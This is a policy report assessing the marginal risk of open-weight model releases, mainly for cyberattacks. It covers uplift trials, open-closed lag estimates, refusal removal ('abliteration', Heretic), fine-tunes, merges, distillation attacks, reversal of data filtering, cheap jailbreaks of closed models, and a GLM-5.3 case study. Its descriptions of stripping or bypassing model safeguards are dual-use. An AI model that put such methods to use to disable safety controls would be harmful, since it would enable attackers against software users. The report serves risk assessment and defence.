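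Amazon's 2026 trial, described above, used internet access as its baseline, as Meta had in 2024. Gupta and colleagues selected participants from more than 2,000 registrants and tried to give each group a similar mix of experience with language models. They set out to measure uplift over existing public tools, but by July 2026 those tools included capable open-weight models such as GLM-5.2. The trial therefore measured uplift over an older set of tools than attackers had. Amazon also did not name the model, so the trial can't serve as a public assessment of any particular open-weight release.

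### The assessments compared

The table separates biology from cybersecurity for gpt-oss because OpenAI used different baselines for the two.

| Assessment | Baseline | Elicitation of the new model | Elicitation of the baseline | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, chemical and biological weapons (2024) | Internet only | Teams of two used it alongside the internet for six hours | Teams of two had the same time without it | No significant uplift |
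| Llama 3 405B, cybersecurity (2024) | Search engine only | Experts and novices used it with search for one hour | The same people had spent an earlier hour with search alone | No significant uplift |
| gpt-oss-120b, biology (2025) | Three open-weight models, Perplexity Deep Research and helpful-only o3 | Removal of refusals, biology training and a browser | No malicious fine-tuning; jailbreaks on one test, browsing for some comparators and a version of o3 that did not refuse | Small increase over open models; below o3 on most of OpenAI's tests |
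| gpt-oss-120b, cybersecurity (2025) | Public version of o3 only | Removal of refusals, cybersecurity training, software tools and repeated attempts | No malicious fine-tuning; o3 rarely refused | No better than o3; all models scored 0% on simulated networks without hints |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small (2026) | Existing open-weight models | Suppressed refusals and a fine-tuning study, plus outside testing of Inkling | Not described in the model cards | No material uplift beyond existing open-weight models |

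## How much sooner does an open release make a capability available?

The assessments of Llama 3, gpt-oss and Inkling mainly compared each model with tools that already existed. A developer can also compare a model with what would have been released next without it. If another company would soon have published an equally capable model, the release mostly gives attackers the capability sooner. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by an earlier argument that if Anthropic's Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April 2026, the result would have been "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

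An acceleration can still do a great deal of harm. A rough formula is:

**added harm ≈ (extra harm per month × months brought forward) + lasting change − defenders' gains**

The extra harm per month is the harm in a month with the model freely available, minus the harm in the same month without it. The months brought forward are those between the release and the date when an equally capable open-weight model would otherwise have appeared. The lasting change is any difference in harm that remains after that date, for example because the released model is much cheaper to run than the one that would have come instead.

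### A worked example

Suppose a release causes $200 million of extra harm a month, and no equal open-weight model would otherwise have appeared for five months. If we ignore the last two terms, the added harm is $1 billion. If a rival would have released one after two months, the release adds only $400 million, because the other $600 million of harm would have happened without it.

| When an equal open model would otherwise appear (invented figures) | Months brought forward | Added harm |
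|---|---|---|
| After five months | 5 | $1 billion |
| After two months | 2 | $400 million |
| Even chance of either | 3.5 on average | $700 million |
| Already available | 0 | $0 |

The monthly harm is the same in each case, so a developer and a critic could agree on how dangerous the model is and still produce estimates of the added harm that differ by $600 million, because they disagree about what another company would have done.

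Defenders' gains should be counted the same way as the harm. If the model saves defenders $50 million a month, a developer who expects a rival's release in two months can deduct $100 million from the estimated harm. Later savings don't count, because the rival's model would have provided them anyway.

The formula also assumes that the extra harm continues month after month. A release might instead set off a year of damage that ends once defenders have adapted. Releasing the model five months earlier would then make the damage start sooner but add little to the total, unless defenders would have used those five months to prepare.

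### Estimates of the open-closed lag

Forecasts of what would have become available without a given open release often start from the open-closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Older estimates of this lag were often longer than today's. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a US government report, quotes one submission that estimated the lag at about a year and a half. In another submission, the developer Stability AI counted about 28 months before an open model approached GPT-2, but only about eight months before Llama 2 70B rivalled GPT-3.5.

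Two government institutes published estimates in July 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks that require a long series of steps. It then found closed models with similar results and counted the months between the open and closed releases.

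For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and combined the benchmark results using item response theory. This statistical method estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are.

The research group Epoch AI has its own index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Emberson (2025), in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*, and Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used it to measure general ability. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version restricted to cybersecurity.

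| Estimate | Ability measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson, October 2025 | General | Leading models, on average | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January 2026, on average | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
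| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI summarises its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The narrowing is plausible but is based on two recent models, and the two ranges overlap. But DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on the main simulated network. It did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier and which was not among the best closed models at cybersecurity even then. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

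AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag rose from three months to four. Open-weight models may be catching up in cybersecurity but not overall.

Measuring the lag in months also leaves out price. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker who gets the same ability five months later but at a fortieth of the price can afford many more attempts.

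### How the definition changes the lag

Most estimates look back from the best open-weight model now to when a closed model first had the same ability. Defenders would most like to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed models, but nobody can measure that yet. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis and finds that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. If closed models have just made an unusually large jump, open-weight models may take much longer than 3.4 months to match them. AISI likewise says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

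The measured lag also depends on the end date. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). They count back from October to get a lag of six to seven months, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and counting from then gives about four or five. Unlike a lag measured at release, a lag measured up to the present grows every month until a better open-weight model appears. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

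The choice of benchmark can matter even more. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, but about 36 points behind on PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI wrote. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are. The two tests also measure different skills, so such training may not explain the whole difference. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, which would imply a lag of two months at most, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

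### Closed models that the public can't use

All these estimates depend on the date from which the lag is measured. Suppose a company finishes a closed model in January, gives it to selected partners in March and sells it to the public in June, and an equally capable open-weight model appears in October. The lag is nine months from completion, seven from the partners' access and four from public release. If the company had released the model to the public in March, the lag from public release would have been seven months, even though the open-weight developer was no slower. Closed developers can therefore make this lag look shorter by delaying their own public releases.

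CAISI's results show how large the difference can be. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The best public closed model that CAISI compared it with scored 41%, and Mythos Preview, which only Anthropic's partners could use, scored 57%. (CAISI had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so these figures describe their ability and not what an ordinary customer would get.)

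When assessing the risk from attackers without special access, the lag behind a closed model's public release is more useful, because it measures how long the capability was available only under the developer's controls. The lag behind restricted or unreleased models matters more for preparation, because it shows how much warning people with early access had.

A release brings a capability forward by the time until another open-weight model would have matched it, which neither lag measures. If a developer releases a model five months behind the closed frontier, and its nearest open-weight rival would have released an equally capable one seven months behind, the release brings the capability forward by two months. The timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) suggests that such intervals can be short. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai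 released GLM-5.3 in August. If Kimi K3 was at least as capable as GLM-5.2 and would have come out in July regardless, GLM-5.2 brought that capability forward by about a month.

### What a delay buys

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can act before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Project Glasswing tried to use that time. Its partners had Mythos Preview from April, four or five months before the release of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes the two models as similarly capable.

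Finding flaws proved faster than fixing them. According to Aspen Digital, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects by May 22, and the maintainers had fixed 75. Several asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough. The wider effort was visible in public records by June, when notable organisations published about 1,550 serious flaws by Epoch AI's (2026) count, more than three times the highest monthly figure before the announcement of Mythos Preview.

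People who find a software flaw customarily give the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before they publish the details, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. A lag of four to seven months is long enough for one or two such periods, but if a flaw is found near the end of the lag, the maker has much less time to fix it before the lag ends.

Users then have to install the fix. Companies often need to test an update first so that it doesn't crash their systems, and many updates mean taking a system offline (Axios, *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, 2026). Most cyberattacks target known flaws that companies have not yet patched. A published fix can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw was (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, 2026).

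Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could exploit the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). For each of six Firefox versions released in September and October, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information available at release and up to 48 hours to build an attack. It succeeded against all six. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers met no refusals or other safeguards from Z.ai or any other provider, though they had described the work as a security exercise.

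An attacker starting from nothing would have paid more than $1,000. The researchers spent over $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser, but GLM-5.3 failed to compromise it. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on October 27, so later attempts should be harder. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

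Their results suggest that the most valuable preparation is to shorten the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. Each month of delay lets defenders remove more old flaws, but new fixes keep appearing, and each one reveals a flaw that attackers can exploit until users receive the fix. A delay helps with these only if software makers use it to shorten that time permanently, for instance by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which still leaves several days for an attack that a model can build in 12 hours.

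Opinions differ on how much defenders gain from the release itself. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-hosting company Hugging Face, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, is more optimistic because defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check software before releasing it. These advantages help a large technology company, but they do much less for a hospital, which has to wait for someone else's update and then find time to install it.

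### Would it have happened anyway?

Some people conclude from the short lag that holding back a model is pointless. An article in Lawfare agrees with what it takes to be the view of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, that it is no longer possible to restrict AI's offensive cyber abilities to well-meaning users. Saxe argues that attackers already have powerful open-weight models, so American companies should publish weights more aggressively.

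Timing matters even if a capability would eventually spread anyway. In the formula, eventual spread removes much of the lasting change but leaves the months brought forward, which account for the whole $400 million or $1 billion in the example. The pace of spread could also change. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that has trained open models, told NTIA that open models are held back mainly by a lack of money, and that a few wealthy backers could withdraw their support at any time. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, which implies that governments can influence the pace too.

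A release may speed up other developers, who can study the weights, build on them, or hurry to avoid falling behind. Suppose the release in the example also leads a rival to publish its next, stronger model one month earlier than planned, and that model causes a further $300 million of harm a month. The release is then responsible for $700 million of harm instead of $400 million. A release could also slow development if a rival decides that matching a free model isn't worth the money. The lag estimates can't show whether a release had either effect, because they record only when models appeared.

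The forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose developer A could publish a model now, developer B could publish an equal one in two months, and a third company will publish one in five months whatever happens. Each month of earlier availability adds $200 million of harm, and A and B will each publish only if they expect their own release to add less than $500 million.

| What A and B each expect (invented figures) | Harm added by A's release | Harm added by B's release | Outcome |
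|---|---|---|---|
| The other will publish | $400 million | $0 | Both publish, and together they add $1 billion |
| The other will hold back | $1 billion | $600 million | Neither publishes, and they add nothing |

Both pairs of expectations prove correct. If A and B each expect the other to publish, both do, and each can later cite the other's release as proof that the capability would have spread anyway. Each company calculates its own figure correctly, but $600 million of the harm appears in neither. A rival's later release is therefore weak evidence that an earlier one made no difference, because the rival may have reasoned the same way.

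The argument that a capability would soon be available anyway is much stronger when it rests on specific evidence rather than a general expectation. The clearest evidence is an equal model that people can already download. The next best is a public commitment, such as Moonshot's announcement that it would publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of July, though companies can postpone or cancel releases. A developer with only a forecast can test it by waiting. If it is confident that a rival will publish an equal model within two months, waiting delays use of its own model by two months and may lose it some customers. If the rival doesn't publish, the developer learns that its own release would have made the capability available sooner by a wider margin than it thought, and it still controls the weights.

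## Do fine-tunes, merges and distilled copies count towards the original release?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, attackers may use a derivative that is quite different from the model the developer tested. A derivative is a model made from another by fine-tuning, merging, compression or training on its outputs. A marginal-risk estimate should therefore compare the new model and the derivatives people will make from it with a baseline that includes the derivatives already made from older models.

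### What each kind of derivative changes

| Derivative | How it differs from the original | What it can change for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Has had further training on chosen examples | Fewer refusals, or more skill in one domain |
| "Abliterated" copy | Has edited weights that suppress the internal signal behind refusals | Fewer refusals |
| Merge | Blends the weights of two or more models | Combines one model's willingness with another's skill |
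| Compressed copy | Stores each weight with less precision | Runs on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of ability |
| Distilled model | Is a separate model that has learned from the original's answers | Some of the original's ability, possibly in a smaller model with weaker safeguards |

Different people often carry out different steps in modifying a model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces models without refusals on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It counts 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. Only 24% of the accounts that removed refusals also published compressed copies, and three accounts published 52% of those copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models still circulate.

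Ease of use may matter more than the number of models. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended models without refusals. People created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began months before the number of such models surged, and coincided with the growth of Ollama, a service that makes models easy to download and run. 10a Labs used a language model to classify the applications, and it labelled 25% as explicitly malicious, but people did not check the results.

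Removing a model's refusals matters less when the original rarely refuses. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's test, so a copy with refusals removed (an abliterated model) would have added little on those tasks.

### How many there are and how quickly they appear

Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's models in its August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. People added about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. Alibaba put the total for Qwen at more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Part of the difference may be derivatives on other platforms, since Hugging Face counted only models on its own site.

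Most of these models have few users. According to theCUBE Research, about 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. The number of derivatives is therefore a poor measure of how much risk they add.

Models without refusals began appearing much faster after the late 2025 release of Heretic, a tool that automates the removal of refusals. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. These rates don't measure how long a version without refusals takes to appear after a particular model's release, but automation has probably shortened that time.

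Most of this activity involves small models. About 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a consumer graphics card. A novice's baseline may therefore be a small model without refusals, even when much stronger open-weight models are available to anyone with the hardware to run them.

### Should the original developer count them?

The best argument for counting derivatives is that developers can foresee them. Any developer who publishes a capable model in late 2026 can expect someone to remove its refusals. Tse and colleagues therefore reserve their lowest risk category for models whose risk remains broadly acceptable even after people make uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions.

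A few skilled people can also supply modified models to many others. One Hugging Face account, huihui-ai, published 192 models with refusals removed, and other accounts turned them into about 1,800 compressed copies. Such sharing mainly raises the number of attackers in the formula for expected harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. An assessment of the original image models alone would have missed much of that risk.

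The case against counting derivatives is that some of their ability comes from elsewhere. A team might fine-tune a model on private laboratory data, or use a training method invented after the original release. The developer could not have tested for either. European rules partly reflect this. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "provider" if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That rule assigns legal duties but doesn't determine how much risk the original release added.

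To estimate how much the original release contributed to a fine-tune, an assessor can ask what the fine-tune's makers would have built if the developer had kept the weights private. Suppose a new model M scores 50 on a test and the best existing open model scores 48. A team's private data would raise M's score to 70 and the existing model's to 64.

| How the assessor counts the derivative (invented figures) | Calculation | Points added by releasing M |
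|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50 − 48 | 2 |
| Attributes all of it to M | 70 − 48 | 22 |
| Compares it with what the team would otherwise have built | 70 − 64 | 6 |

The last method is the fairest because it attributes to the release only what the team could not have achieved with another model. If the existing model were too weak to benefit from the private data, M's release would account for nearly all of the 22 points. Removing refusals needs no special data, so an assessor can usually include it in the calculation before release. The assessor can only leave a margin for error to cover methods that don't exist yet.

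Merges are harder to attribute. If a merge needs both one model's reasoning ability and another's tendency to comply with requests, withholding either model would have prevented it. Each release then accounts for the whole gain, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

### When closed models help train open ones

A model can be distilled from a closed model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as widely used and legitimate, for instance when developers make cheaper versions of their own models. In the same post, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If such outputs improve an open-weight model, releasing the closed model has also strengthened the open baseline.

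That post did not name Z.ai, but others have since made allegations about its GLM models:

- By April 2026, there were allegations that Z.ai had distilled GLM 5.1 from Claude Opus 4.6.
- After the release of GLM-5.2 in June, researchers at Graphistry suggested that it might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*).
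- On September 8, three US agencies accused Z.ai and five other Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation" of American models, as reported in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). According to RANE (2026), the most significant accusations concerned DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

These remain allegations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Responding to an earlier accusation against Alibaba, the Chinese researcher Tian Feng called distillation a widely used technique and said the complaints came from anxiety about losing technological dominance (Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

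A White House memorandum of April 23 stated that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The next day, Lebovic (2026) reported in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that GLM 5.1 had outperformed Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from, at finding and exploiting software flaws in ten scenarios. The flaws were not public, so neither model could have memorised them.

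This result is evidence against the claim that a distilled model must be weaker than its source, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai distilled Claude. If Z.ai did, some of GLM 5.1's skill probably came from other training. Ten scenarios are also a small sample, and if Opus 4.6 refused any of the tasks, that could explain part of the difference. Newer closed models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still outperformed GLM 5.1.

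Distilling a model from a closed one doesn't necessarily reduce the risk added by releasing its weights. Suppose the best open model scores 50, and a developer can build one that scores 60 with a closed model's outputs or 53 without them. Publishing the 60-point model's weights raises the score of the best model attackers can download by 10 points. The closed model's release contributed 7 of those points, because the new model would have scored only 53 without its outputs. The open developer can't subtract those 7 points from its figure, since attackers would not have had them without the published weights. The closed developer also underestimates the effect of its release if it counts only what people do through its service.

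Developers of closed models can limit distillation by restricting access, but they may not be able to prevent it. Anthropic reported in September that only one of its misuse cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and that was a case of illicit distillation. Forecasts of when a rival will match a model should therefore account for which closed models the rival can learn from. If closed developers became much better at preventing distillation, the lag between open and closed models might grow.

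### Comparing models with and without refusals

OpenAI applied malicious fine-tuning to gpt-oss but not to its open rivals, which showed how unequal treatment can distort a comparison. Refusals alone can distort it even more. Suppose a new model can complete 50% of a set of harmful tasks and an older one 48%, but each refuses 60% of requests as released, and that removing refusals has no other effect.

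| Versions tested (invented figures) | New model completes | Older model completes | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New without refusals, older as released | 50% | 19% | 31 points higher |
| Both without refusals | 50% | 48% | 2 points higher |
| New as released, older without refusals | 20% | 48% | 28 points lower |

The middle row comes closest to an attacker's real choice, because people can download or make versions of both models without refusals.

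Uncensored models don't always comply with requests, so an assessor can't correct the figures by assuming that they do. A 2025 survey by Sokhansanj, cited by 10a Labs, found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Removing refusals can also change other behaviour. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares original and abliterated versions of a Gemma model and a Qwen model on 21,600 simulated decisions about share prices. Abliteration made Gemma less confident and Qwen more confident. The experiment didn't involve harmful tasks, but it suggests that assessors should test each modified model instead of applying a standard correction.

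Using the abliterated versions already in circulation would show what ordinary users have, though a well-resourced attacker might make a better one.

### When to test again

Tse and colleagues propose "delta evaluation triggers", which are changes that require a developer to retest the affected parts of a model instead of relying on an earlier assessment. The triggers are material changes to the model's training data, training after the main run, architecture, tool use and agent abilities, or to how the developer releases it.

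Under this rule, OpenAI would probably have had to run at least a short retest of gpt-oss-safeguard instead of relying on its gpt-oss assessment.

The triggers work best for changes the developer makes itself. Other people make most derivatives and have no duty to tell the developer about them. Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring publicly hosted derivatives, but nobody can fully test around 200 new Qwen models a day. A developer could instead retest when:

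- a version without refusals becomes widely used;
- a compressed copy brings the model within reach of many more attackers;
- a fine-tune or merge shows a large gain in a dangerous skill;
- someone publishes a method, such as Heretic, that works on many models.

Download counts can help developers decide which derivatives to test first, but a specialised model could do serious harm with only a few users. Some tools can infer which base model a derivative came from, and developers can also embed identifying marks in their weights. Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat both methods with some effort. Developers can still warn defenders and correct the baseline for the next release by retesting the derivatives they do find.

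### Can filtering training data limit derivatives?

A developer can also remove hazardous material from the training data, so that anyone who later removes the refusals gets a model that complies but still lacks the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models on data with and without certain biology texts. They measured dangerous knowledge by proxy, using harmless questions.

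The filtered models kept their general abilities and withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant material. Attackers usually need no more than a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after the main training. Training on unrelated text quickly weakened one of those safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

That is a large improvement, but the starting cost was very low. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a model. In their own experiments, the researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models, then restored the lost performance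 for at most about $80. The cost rose with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model had only 3 billion parameters.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by suppressing medical knowledge during training. Restoring that knowledge in a 1-billion-parameter model took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data as after filtering alone. If the method worked as well on a larger model, it might raise the cost of a $100 attack to about $2,000. That could deter a novice, but probably not a professional team.

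How well filtering works also depends on the subject and on how the developer does it. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works better for whole areas of science than for narrow topics or for behaviors such as refusing requests. They cite gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering can limit hacking skills without removing the closely related skills that defenders need.

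An attacker can get around a filtered model's missing knowledge by supplying the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could answer questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding another safeguard reduced this ability, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model would offer limited uplift in such cases, because the attacker could use a search tool directly. However, novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues did much better on some tasks with models than with web search alone, so a filtered model might still help them use what they find.

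Filtering one model also does little if an equally capable unfiltered one is already available, because attackers can use that instead. Filtering can reduce risk most when the new model is more capable than existing open ones. The benefit lasts only until someone restores the missing knowledge or releases an equally capable unfiltered model.

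## What does GLM-5.3 look like under each baseline?

GLM-5.3 is a useful example because several outside groups have tested it, and their results cover most of the baselines described above. Z.ai announced the model on August 14, 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company considered it so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that the company published the weights on August 28.

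GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, the training done after a model's main training run. Z.ai calls the model's hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected, but Axios reports that the company had also trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities.

### The scores Z.ai published

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), includes three cybersecurity tests. CyberGym uses 1,507 tasks to measure how well a model finds known vulnerabilities. ExploitGym counts how many of 869 exploit-building tasks a model completes within a time limit. ExploitBench, which CAISI had also used on GLM-5.2, has 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

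| Model | Access | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym tasks completed in 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed, public | 78.1% | 40.0% | 120 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed, public | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed, public | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |

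GLM-5.3 is level with the best public closed models on CyberGym. It leads Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by less than one point, and with this many tasks, a gap of up to about 2.6 points could be due to chance. It is far behind those models on both exploit-building tests.

CyberGym is also the less informative test for estimating risk. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a company blog post, points out that CyberGym doesn't measure how well a model finds new vulnerabilities. When CyberGym's creators looked for unknown vulnerabilities, they got 759 crashes, but manual checks confirmed only 9 new vulnerabilities.

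The ExploitGym results depend on how fast each model runs. Z.ai based the time limits on typical speeds of 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 could produce nearly three times as much text in the same time. With two hours each, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks and Kimi K3 completed 36. When Kimi K3 had six hours, enough to produce about as much text as GLM-5.3 could in two, it completed 70, which reduced GLM-5.3's lead from 69 tasks to 35. The 69-task lead is the relevant one for an attacker who is short of time and can run both models at those speeds.

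The card labels Fable 5's scores "w/ fallback", which suggests that an older model answered when Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request. This probably didn't happen often on ExploitBench, because Fable 5 scored 78.0%, far above Opus 4.8's 40.0%. An ordinary customer whose exploit requests went to an Opus model would get much less help than the 78.0% implies.

### Five comparisons, five conclusions

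The ExploitBench scores support very different conclusions about the same release.

| Baseline | Comparator's score | GLM-5.3's difference | Conclusion an assessor might draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's previous model | GLM-5.2: 24.4% | 30.0 points higher | Exploit-building ability more than doubled |
| Other open models | Kimi K3: 32.2% | 22.2 points higher | A large increase in what anyone can download |
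| Public closed model that handles redirected requests | Opus 4.8: 40.0% | 14.4 points higher | A moderate increase |
| Best public closed model, fully usable | Fable 5: 78.0% | 23.6 points lower | No increase |
| Restricted closed model | Mythos Preview: 57%, in an earlier CAISI test | About 3 points lower | No increase, though few attackers could use the comparator |

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* objected to comparing a model with its developer's own previous model. A developer that improves its models in small, frequent steps will look safe by this standard. But GLM-5.3 was a large step for Z.ai, so this comparison gives the largest increase of the five baselines.

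GLM-5.3 shares a base model with GLM-5.2, which complicates the comparison between them. Attackers already had GLM-5.2's weights, so a team able to match Z.ai's post-training could in principle have made a similar model themselves. For such a team, the release mostly saved time and money. Very few attackers could have done this, and for the rest the 30-point gain was real. An assessment of GLM-5.2 in June could also have greatly underestimated what further training would achieve. OpenAI's attempts to improve gpt-oss at hacking had brought only small gains, while Z.ai more than doubled its model's ExploitBench score in about two months.

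Compared with other open models, GLM-5.3 mainly added the ability to build exploits. A version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 83.3% on CyberGym, close enough to GLM-5.3's score that the difference could be chance. An assessor who looked only at CyberGym could therefore have reported minimal marginal risk over existing open models, much as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

The comparison with public closed models depends on how likely an attacker is to get past their safeguards. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting full use of Fable 5 and otherwise relies on Kimi K3. On average, GLM-5.3 then raises the ExploitBench score of the attacker's best model by 20 points. If the chance is 90%, the gain is 2 points. These gains are in test scores, not in the chance of a successful attack, and they hold only if the models are substitutes.

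A more useful baseline would be a capable closed model with weak safeguards, such as Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which FAR.AI had found cheap to jailbreak. Z.ai's card includes neither model, so it can't show how much GLM-5.3 added for an attacker already using one of them.

Anthropic ran its own tests comparing GLM-5.3 with the restricted baseline, Mythos Preview, which only Anthropic's partners could use. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3 therefore gave nearly everyone else a class of ability that they could previously get only with strong safeguards in place.

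### Who tested the model, and what they found

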